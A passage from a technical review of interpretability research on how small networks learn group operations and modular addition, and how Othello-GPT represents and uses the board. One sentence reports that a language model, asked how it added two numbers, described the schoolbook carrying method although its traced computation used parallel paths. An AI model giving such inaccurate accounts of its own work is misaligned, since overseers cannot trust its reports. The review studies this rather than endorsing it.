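| No difference | 2 | 3 |
| A rotation | −1 | 0 |
| A swap | 0 | 1 |

The trace is always one less than the number of shared placements, so a network that counts placements gets the same scores as one that uses matrices. Testing the weights for representations doesn't distinguish the two either, because a neuron that works with cosets will also pass. The matrix for b determines where the first corner of the triangle goes, so a number that depends only on that corner's destination is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, plus a constant. But the coset account is narrower, because it allows only three different values on S3, while most weighted sums of the entries would take six.

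Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence that the representations mattered. In their main S5 network, the sign representation and a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle representation accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the four-dimensional matrices for ab raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

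Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. Almost all the neurons received inputs that were constant on each coset of some subgroup, which the matrix account does not predict. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from multiplication of the ±1 values of the sign representation.

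They also changed the networks to test their account. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons did no harm, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Neurons that detect cancellation should behave this way, but the result doesn't favour the coset account over the matrix one, because a product of two matrices also stays the same if both change sign and reverses if only one does. A better test made the neurons output absolute values, so that a mismatch could never look like a match. The loss fell, as the coset account implies.

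Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the two accounts. On the triangle, each matrix rearranges the three corners. The number a neuron receives for b is the position of a moved corner along some direction. That number is a function of the matrix, as in Chughtai and colleagues' account, but it has only one value per coset, as in Stander and colleagues'. In S5, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each pair of corners has a neuron, or several that together do the same job.

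Wu and colleagues then tested how much of a network's accuracy they could prove from each explanation. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network, then calculates a minimum accuracy for the real network by bounding how far it can deviate from the idealised one. Trying every input would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good bound with less computation. For S5, using their own explanation took a third of the time needed to try every input, and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bounds. These proofs are stronger evidence than a close fit on average, but for the other 55% of networks they don't show whether the explanation was incomplete or the bound too loose.

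Different networks use different representations. Chughtai and colleagues had expected S5 networks to prefer simple ones, with at most four dimensions, because the two four-dimensional representations are the smallest that distinguish all 120 rearrangements. They expected the choice between those two to be arbitrary. In 50 runs, however, networks commonly learned five-dimensional representations, and they favoured one of the two four-dimensional representations even though the other performs better for the same total weight size. The number of representations also varied between networks. Lower-dimensional representations were still more common overall, so the results contradict the specific prediction but don't rule out a weaker preference for simplicity. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only in its weak form.

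### A common description for all of them

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, and that it also fits the coset circuits in permutation networks. They model the algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5 must be 14. The first remainder allows the coset 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, the second allows the coset 4, 9 and 14, and only 14 is in both.

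A prime modulus has no useful cosets of this kind, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate ones. For example, a neuron might respond to numbers in a wave of frequency 11. With modulus 66, a step of 6 is exactly one full wave, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form an exact coset. With modulus 67, each step of 6 falls short of a full wave by 1/67, so the neuron responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12, and the difference grows with further steps. The numbers that get a positive response form an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and several frequencies together single out one number.

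This account implies that networks need surprisingly few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues consider m frequencies chosen at random for a modulus n, with the score used by the clock. They prove that the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of n = 113, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times as large needs six. In trained networks with and without attention, up to four layers deep, the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of the modulus. Nearly every neuron in the first layer followed a single wave. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of settings, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

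McCracken and colleagues had first hypothesized, more specifically, that networks trained with a composite modulus would learn the exact Chinese remainder theorem. Networks did prefer frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one of these, along with others that don't divide it. The researchers proposed the approximate version after seeing this, so its fit to which frequencies networks learn is weaker evidence than its success in predicting how many they learn.

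McCracken and colleagues' account doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because two networks can narrow down the answer in the same way overall and still compute the steps differently. But the abstract algorithm restores a kind of universality by leaving out details, including the pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b, which someone would need to know to predict which sums a damaged network gets wrong. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn approximate cosets, but they tested only modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations.

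### Theory that followed the discovery

Several theorists have tried to derive the waves from the task and the training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for the weights of a network that adds perfectly, with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Suppose a neuron receives cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. Squaring this sum produces cos(A + B + φ + ψ) along with other terms. If each neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(C + φ + ψ), summing over many neurons with different shifts cancels everything except a multiple of cos(A + B − C). This shows that such a network can add using waves, but not that training will produce them.

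Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, gave a reason why networks learn waves. The margin is the right answer's smallest lead over the best wrong answer across all inputs. Simply scaling up the weights increases it, so margins are compared between networks whose weights have the same total size. Networks like Gromov's have the largest possible margin when they reach the lowest possible training loss with a very small penalty on the weights. Morwani and colleagues proved that this margin requires each neuron to use a wave of a single frequency and the network as a whole to use every frequency. They extended the argument to other groups, and Wu and colleagues note that the result there matches the representations Chughtai and colleagues had found.

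These derivations came after Nanda's first write-up in 2022, so they explain a known result. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to sums of k numbers instead of two, where there was less earlier work to draw on. They proved that 2²ᵏ⁻² · (p − 1) neurons are enough for a network to reach the maximum margin, and that such a network uses every frequency. For four numbers modulo 47, that is 2,944 neurons. They trained a network of that width on half of the roughly 4.9 million possible inputs. Nearly every neuron followed a single frequency, and the network used all 23 frequencies about equally often. This confirms the prediction for the kind of network the theorem describes.

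This pattern of using every frequency doesn't carry over to other kinds of network. Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) found that a network that reads its input one symbol at a time also learns the Fourier algorithm, with six to eight frequencies. Removing any one of six frequencies left accuracy above 99%, while removing four reduced it to 28%. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding use all the frequencies, but that adding either an embedding or a second layer sharply reduces the number, though they don't know why.

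A result about the best possible network also doesn't explain how training reaches it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) raises a related problem with Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, which divide training into phases without explaining the optimisation behind those phases.

### Predictions fixed before training

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated from a group's multiplication table what a network's embedding should contain. Each coordinate of an S5 embedding is a list of 120 numbers, one per rearrangement. A representation with d dimensions supplies d² lists, one for each entry of its matrices. Jeong and colleagues argue that a network generalises when its embedding is built mainly from all the lists supplied by a set of representations that together distinguish every member of the group. For S5, the smallest such collection has 16 lists,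 and either of the two four-dimensional representations supplies one.

Their argument rests on symmetry. Combining the first input with a fixed rearrangement on the left changes the answer in the same way, so the task is the same except that its elements have new names. The same is true of combining the second input with a fixed rearrangement on the right. They prove that only collections made of whole representations are unaffected by all such renamings. Gradient descent doesn't have to respect this symmetry, however, so they still had to find out whether trained networks would end up with such collections.

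In twenty ordinary runs on S5, networks reached 95% test accuracy after a median of 64,050 steps. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the embedding to the predicted lists from the start, the median fell to 150 steps. Starting with the embedding only partly aligned with those lists also shortened the delay, but partial alignment with a random collection of the same size made no difference. They had proposed five formulas in advance for how the delay depends on initial alignment. The best one, fitted only to the runs that started partly aligned with the predicted lists, predicted an ordinary median of 63,158 steps, an error of 1.4%.

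Jeong and colleagues also calculated how well a network could do without the necessary lists. If the embedding contains only the sign representation, the network can only tell even rearrangements from odd ones. That leaves 60 equally likely answers, so accuracy cannot exceed 1/60. Across 163 restricted set-ups, accuracy levelled off within 3% of the calculated limit on average. The match is impressive, but the limit would hold whatever training favours, because a network can't use information it never receives. They accept that their claim about the delay rests on the timing experiments alone.

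Networks trained without intervention moved towards the predicted lists long before test accuracy rose. At the end of training, these lists made up a median of 90% of the embedding (measured by squared size), compared with the 13% expected by chance. For much of the delay, the part of the scores that reflected the group's structure was almost entirely the sign representation, which cannot solve the task. Increasing the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.1, which is further evidence against Millidge's random-walk explanation.

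The prediction holds up fairly well, with exceptions. In eight of the twenty runs, the predicted lists made up only 33 to 58% of the embedding, but those networks still generalised. All twenty chose the same one of the two tied representations, which the theory doesn't explain. The representation learned for S5 was also unsurprising, because Chughtai and colleagues had already found networks that preferred a four-dimensional one. However, the calculation also applies to groups that nobody had examined in this way, and supplying the calculated lists removed the delay on all twelve groups tested. It can't be used on ordinary data because it needs a task with a known group structure.

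### Addition in large language models

Language models learn ordinary rather than modular addition from text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the models they studied rely on many heuristics instead of one procedure. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and the model gives the right answer because many of these neurons make it more likely.

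In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the models they examined represent a number in a form that resembles a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, while the others are circular, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

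These accounts may overlap more than their conclusions suggest. A circle that repeats every 10 encodes the last digit, and a neuron that follows a wave with that period responds most strongly to certain last digits. One researcher could call that neuron a heuristic and another could call it part of a clock, much as the S5 neurons fitted both the matrix and coset explanations. The language model's periods probably come from its training data, since people write numbers in base ten, which makes 10 and 100 useful periods. The small networks' frequencies, by contrast, varied from run to run.

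## The board state inside an Othello-playing transformer

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network trained only on records of Othello games would represent the board, even though the board was never part of its input.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board.

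For example, suppose the discs on D4 and E5 are black and those on D5 and E4 are white. Black can play C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6, each of which traps one black disc between the new white disc and the one on E4. If White plays C4, the disc on D4 turns white.

The list of moves shows which squares are occupied. Disc colours are harder to work out, because a disc may change colour many times after it is placed.

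Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million weights. It receives a game as a list of moves, with a different symbol for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Since the moves were random, the best the network could do was spread its probability over the legal ones. They trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games between people.

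One prediction, which Li and colleagues connect with Bender and Koller's argument, was that such training yields surface statistics, in this case a long list of correlations between moves. A rival prediction was that the network would represent the board and use that representation to choose moves. A 2021 chess study by Toshniwal and colleagues had already favoured the second prediction. Their network predicted legal moves so well that it appeared to track the board, but they didn't examine how it might represent the board.

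On games it had never seen, Othello-GPT's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check whether Othello-GPT had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the performance.

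A large enough collection of correlations could still explain why the network plays legal moves. The test is also fairly lenient, because it checks only the network's top-ranked move. A network that always found one legal move would score perfectly even if it couldn't identify the others.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations of a single layer. Some probes were linear, and others had a small layer of neurons that let them combine activations in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate that each type of probe reached in any layer.

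| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about half the time. Probes do better than that even on an untrained network, because random weights preserve some information about which moves the players made. If the non-linear probes had been computing the board from the list of moves, they should also have done well on the untrained network, but they did hardly better there than the linear ones.

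To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. They chose a square and applied gradient descent to the activations, keeping the weights fixed, until the probe classified the square differently. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers because later layers partly restored the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

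Suppose Black has opened with C5 and an edit turns the disc on D5 back to white. White can still play C4 and E6, can no longer play C6, and can now play B5, D3 and F5. No real game leads to this position, because Black's first move always turns a disc black.

Li and colleagues compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If the board allowed five moves, for example, they took the network's top five and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones that were missing. On 1,000 boards that legal play could reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors with edited activations and 2.68 with unedited ones. On 1,000 boards that no legal game reaches, it averaged 0.06 and 2.59.

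The unreachable boards are the best evidence against the view that the network relies only on surface statistics. The training data contained no examples of what follows such a position, so the network couldn't have memorized the legal moves. The editing procedure didn't supply them either, because it used gradient descent only to change the probe's classification of one square, without any information about legal moves.

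Li and colleagues also used edits to map which squares mattered for a particular prediction. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the network trained on championship games, which fits the fact that good players consider more than whether a move is legal.

These experiments confirm that the network represents the board and uses that representation, contrary to the prediction that it would learn only surface statistics. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies agree that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

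### A code for "mine" and "yours"

The poor results of the linear probes raised a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. If it is right, one can read a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations and change it by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Mikolov and colleagues.

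The hypothesis has some support from how networks are built. Each layer mostly takes weighted sums of its input, so a later neuron can easily pick out whatever combination of linear features it needs. It would also help researchers split a feature into the contributions of each earlier part of a transformer, because the activations passed along are the sum of those contributions. But Li and colleagues had concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

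Before anyone knew the answer, researchers disagreed about whether the model's representation of the board was linear. Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected the representation to be truly non-linear.

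Nanda found the answer after noticing neurons that were active on every other move. One responded to a black disc on one square and a white disc on another when it was Black's turn, and to the opposite colours when it was White's. The network has to predict moves for both players under the same rules, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. Nanda therefore tried probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty.

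Two consecutive moves show why a linear probe for colour fails if the network uses this code. After Black opens with C5, it is White's turn, so the disc on C5 is "yours". After White replies with C4, it is Black's turn and the same disc is "mine". An activation that is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours" would change from −1 to +1, although the disc stays black. A probe that learned from the first position that −1 means black would classify the disc as white in the second.

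Giving the probe a second activation that indicates whose turn it is doesn't help. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black whenever m and t are equal. A linear probe computes um + vt + b, with fixed numbers u, v and b, and answers "black" if the result is positive. For the two cases in which the disc is black, it needs

u + v + b > 0 and −u − v + b > 0,

which together imply that b is positive. For the two cases in which the disc is white, it needs

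u − v + b < 0 and −u + v + b < 0,

which imply that b is negative. No choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions. A non-linear probe can simply compute |m + t| − 1, which is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Li and colleagues' probes probably did something similar.

With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With colour labels, Nanda and colleagues measured at most 75.0% for linear probes and 98.7% for non-linear ones.

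In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated a baseline for judging these figures. He trained classifiers that received information about who had placed each disc but did not compute flips. They predicted colour correctly on 80% of squares, which is better than Nanda and colleagues' linear colour probes and about as good as Li and colleagues', so those probes were no evidence that the network kept track of flips. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline was 81%, and a linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that and a perfect score.

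Nanda and colleagues then repeated the editing experiment with a much simpler method. They added the "mine" direction for a square to the activations in every layer to turn an opponent's disc there into the player's own, and added the "empty" direction to remove a disc. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves.

| Method | Changing a disc's colour | Removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
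| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent with a non-linear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Adding a direction worked at least as well as the more elaborate method. Its success is also harder to explain away, because the directions for a square are the same in every game, while gradient descent, used in the more elaborate method, can adjust all the activations to suit each position.

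This confirms Olah's prediction and overturns the conclusion that the board representation is essentially non-linear. But it is harder to count as a success for the general hypothesis, which didn't specify which features to look for. Whenever a linear probe fails, a defender can say that researchers looked for the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues concede something close to this. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call that a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. The code in Othello-GPT is less open to this objection, because the rules of the game distinguish "mine" from "yours" and adding the directions has the expected effect.

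Later work also found that the directions share structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, note that ordinary linear probes treat the 192 combinations of a square and its state as unrelated. They trained a probe that had to build each combination from one list of numbers for the square and another for its state. It reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many adjustable numbers as an ordinary probe. About 60% of the squares with the most similar lists were neighbours on the board, far more than when they replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same positions.

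Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself builds its board in this way. Their edits again produced almost no errors, even when changing several squares at once. However, the researchers tried ten strengths for every edit in each test case, which makes success easier. They also list features in other networks that don't fit a single direction, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The linear representation hypothesis therefore needs refining as a claim about networks in general.

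### Smaller networks and larger ones

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. Linear probes on the eight-layer network reached 99.5% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" and about 76% for colour, close to what Nanda and colleagues found.

Hazineh and colleagues' smallest network had one layer with a single attention head, and about 95% of its predicted moves were legal. Linear probes could recover the board from one-layer networks almost as well as from the first layer of the large network. To test whether the networks used this board, the researchers took a position with two possible next moves. They ran the network on one move, edited its activations to match the board after the other, and checked whether its predictions changed accordingly. The predictions did so in a network with four layers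 and one head, but not in the one-layer networks.

A network can therefore predict mostly legal moves and contain a readable board without using that board. The one-layer result is less surprising than it sounds, because little more than a weighted sum remains between that layer and the output, which leaves almost no computation to turn a board into legal moves. The same reasoning applies to the eight-layer network, where edits in the last two layers had no effect even though the probes there were close to their highest accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues think the network finishes computing the board in the middle layers and uses it there.

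Even the large network may not always rely on the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. Most of the few squares still empty by then are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. However, editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network seems to combine the board with simpler rules.

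Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. They trained each model on Othello both from scratch and after ordinary training on text. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, with or without earlier training on text. Training on text first often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

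Yuan and Søgaard also claim "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding", which they explain as a model's ability to identify the right positions on a board without having seen one. But the results they give measure how closely two models' activations for the same games match after a linear map from one set to the other. The cosine similarities, which equal 100% for lists of numbers that point in exactly the same direction, ranged from 69% to 97%.

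Two models could score highly on this measure without representing the board, because both process the same lists of moves. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, 27% to 38% of the moves they predicted in random games were illegal. The study is good evidence that many kinds of transformer can learn to predict legal moves, but it does not test the prediction that they all represent the board.

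### What a closed world says about text

Othello is a small game with exact rules, and the list of moves determines the board. Othello-GPT also had nothing else to learn. Distinguishing "mine", "yours" and "empty" takes two directions per square, or 128 for the whole board, and the network has 512 activations at each position. A language model has to cover a vast range of subjects on which its text gives only partial information, and rough correlations may often lower its loss with less of the network's capacity than a detailed model of the world would need.

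The championship network gives this objection some support. Non-linear probes recovered the board state from it much less accurately than from the network trained on random games. But it was trained on less than a hundredth as many games, so it isn't clear whether the cause was the smaller amount of data or the strategies of human players.

One reply is that Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that next-symbol prediction can yield only surface statistics. This leaves open how often other networks learn something similar, which presumably depends on how much a world model would improve their predictions.

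Yuan and Søgaard go further and present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. That doesn't follow, because Bender and Koller define meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate, and random Othello moves communicate nothing. Bender and Koller's argument about Java is closer to this case, since a board follows from moves much as a program's output follows from its code. But Othello-GPT doesn't test that argument either, because its training data reflected the board at every step, through the moves that came next, while the model they imagined would be trained without the results of running any program.

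Another reply is to look for similar representations in models trained on text. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes can recover the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations when it processes their names. Garg checked how well spelling alone could predict these coordinates. Short sequences of letters accounted for 61% of the variance in coordinates for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States, but the published probes recovered between 63% and 77% of the remaining variance. For places within New York City, the probes did no better than spelling. Garg's comparison doesn't test whether the model uses these coordinates when it generates text.

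## How the Othello network computes its board, and whether that makes a coherent world model

Many readers of the Othello work have concluded that if the network represents the board, it must also have learned the rules of the game, presumably as one compact procedure. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), for instance, describes the network as having learned a hidden model of both "the game rules and board state". Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang gave a reason to expect training to produce this. The rules are few and simple, so learning the board and the rules is probably the most efficient way to play legally without memorising games.

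The probes and edits don't support this conclusion. A probe reads the board after the network has computed it, and an edit swaps in a different board at the same point. Neither shows how the network gets from the list of moves to the board, or from the board to the legal moves. The network might use a procedure that works for any square and any direction, or thousands of separate rules that each cover a few squares, and either could produce the same board in the same activations.

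### One rule for one line of squares

The network can easily compute which squares are occupied. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, some attention heads in the first layer simply pass on which squares players have used. Computing who owns each disc is harder.

In 2024, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT computes its board with a bag of heuristics, much as Nikankin and colleagues concluded about arithmetic in language models. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the same Othello project, describes one of these heuristics. A4 is a square on the edge, and B4, C4 and D4 run from it towards the centre. If a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

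Suppose White plays A4 when the discs on B4 and C4 are black and the one on D4 is white. The move traps the two black discs and turns them white. Black moves next, so all three discs are now "yours", and the rule is right. But A4 can also be legal because it traps a black disc on B5 against a white one on C6. If no white disc closes the line beyond B4 and C4, the discs there stay black and are "mine" for Black, but the rule still applies and wrongly pushes them toward "yours".

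The case study checked 50 games. The neuron failed to respond to A4 in only six, and in each of those B4 or C4 was empty. Attention heads signal that a player has used B4, and without that signal another neuron suppresses this one. In seven games the neuron was active although B4 or C4 should have been "mine". The network corrected the error in all seven, but in six it did so only in the fourth or fifth layer.

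The case study measured the rule's contribution in only one position, where it accounted for 20 to 25% of the network's shift from uncertainty about C4 to "yours". Two other neurons also pushed squares in that line toward "yours". This is good evidence that the rule exists, but the case study traced contributions without ablating the neuron, and it did not establish whether the network computes the whole board from rules like this.

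### Describing neurons with decision trees

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched for such rules on a larger scale. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the state of the board and the latest move. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions such as "is C3 yours?", and these had at most four questions on any path. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons respond when a particular move becomes legal along a particular diagonal.

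In every layer except the last, the researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activations, made its predictions much worse.

They also tested whether the neurons are as specialised as the trees suggest. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They ablated the neurons that respond to one pattern and compared positions with that pattern to positions with the other. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the targeted pattern and in 8% of positions with the other.

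A single procedure for checking lines should have been impaired about equally in both cases, so the network seems to use partly separate neurons for different lines. But the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, presumably because other neurons do some of the same work. Some positions may also have allowed the move through a third line.

The trees leave much of the network unexplained. They start from the true board, so they mainly describe how the network finds legal moves once it has the board. They work best in the sixth and seventh layers and worse in the earlier layers, where the network computes the board. They also miss any rule that needs five or more conditions.

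### Whether a more compact procedure is possible

Two findings are mild evidence that the network uses some more general mechanisms, not just a bag of heuristics. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can identify which discs the latest move turned over. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites a 2025 student project by Jim Maar, which found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the board. The evidence is mild because local rules could still determine which discs change, even if many squares share a signal that means "this disc has just changed colour".

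Some readers of Lin and colleagues' report replied that local rules may be close to the best a transformer of this kind can do. An ordinary program would update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps in a row, but Othello-GPT has eight layers. When a layer processes move 20, it can use what lower layers computed for move 19, but not what higher layers computed. The board after move 19 is complete only around the middle of the network, too late for the earlier layers that would need it to work out the board after move 20. The network therefore can't apply one update to the previous board and has to work out all the squares at once from partial results. Rules that are usually right, followed by corrections, are a reasonable way to do that.

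If this is correct, training may find an efficient solution, as Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang thought, but they may have been wrong about what an efficient solution looks like. The exact rules are short to write down, but applying them in order takes many steps. Hubinger and colleagues similarly noted that a penalty on running time favours ready-made heuristics.

A compact procedure can also look like a mass of unrelated rules when it runs in parallel. A program that checks every line from every square becomes a long list of local checks if someone writes out each repetition. The neurons that respond to lines could be copies of one template. The A4 rule is different because it is a guess that usually works and doesn't follow from the rules of Othello.

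### Do the same positions allow the same continuations?

A network built from error-prone rules might still behave as though it had the exact rules. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised tests for this that need only the network's outputs. The tests apply to any process with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

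A model can propose legal moves without tracking the board, so checking only its next move doesn't show whether it has a coherent world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two different states can also allow the same moves for more than a hundred turns before a difference appears.

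Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, and the network fails on that pair if it allows some continuation after one but not after the other. For example, if an Othello game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, the openings C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 produce the same board with the same player to move. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

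The distinction test takes pairs of sequences that lead to different states, where some continuations are legal after one sequence and illegal after the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also separates correctly, and precision is the share of the network's separations that are correct.

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks and to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route was a list of compass directions from a start to a destination on a map of 4,580 intersections. The researchers generated the routes from taxi pickup and drop-off points, either by finding the shortest route or by taking random turns. They also introduced detours by replacing 10% of the network's choices, at random, with random legal ones, and counted how many games or routes remained valid.

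| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |

The Othello network that most of the interpretability work examined therefore passed these tests. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites the tests as evidence that such models fail to form coherent representations in games like Othello, but that is true only of the network trained on championship games.

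The taxi networks did well on the usual measures. Nearly all their proposed turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes and 99% in the one trained on random routes. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the random-route network scored 100% for compression. The failures appeared only when they compared longer continuations.

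They also tried to draw the street map that this network's routes implied. It included streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just isolated random mistakes.

The compression scores are strict, though. A pair scores zero if even one of 30 sampled continuations fails, and a move whose probability changes from 1.1% to 0.9% is enough to cause a failure. The order of moves in a championship game may also help predict how the players will continue. The detours are better evidence against the championship network because it made illegal moves after them.

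### What networks learn easily after training

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks generalise from a little new data as a world model would suggest. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so openings leading to the same board shared a label. They trained a network further on 100 labelled examples and recorded its predictions for other openings, then repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that groups openings by the board they reach should make the same prediction for openings with the same board, and its predictions for different boards should be unrelated.

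A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, while one starting from random weights scored 0.71. For separating different boards, the pretrained transformer scored 0.62 and the other 0.84. The pretrained transformer was especially likely to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it generalises according to which moves are legal rather than the board itself.

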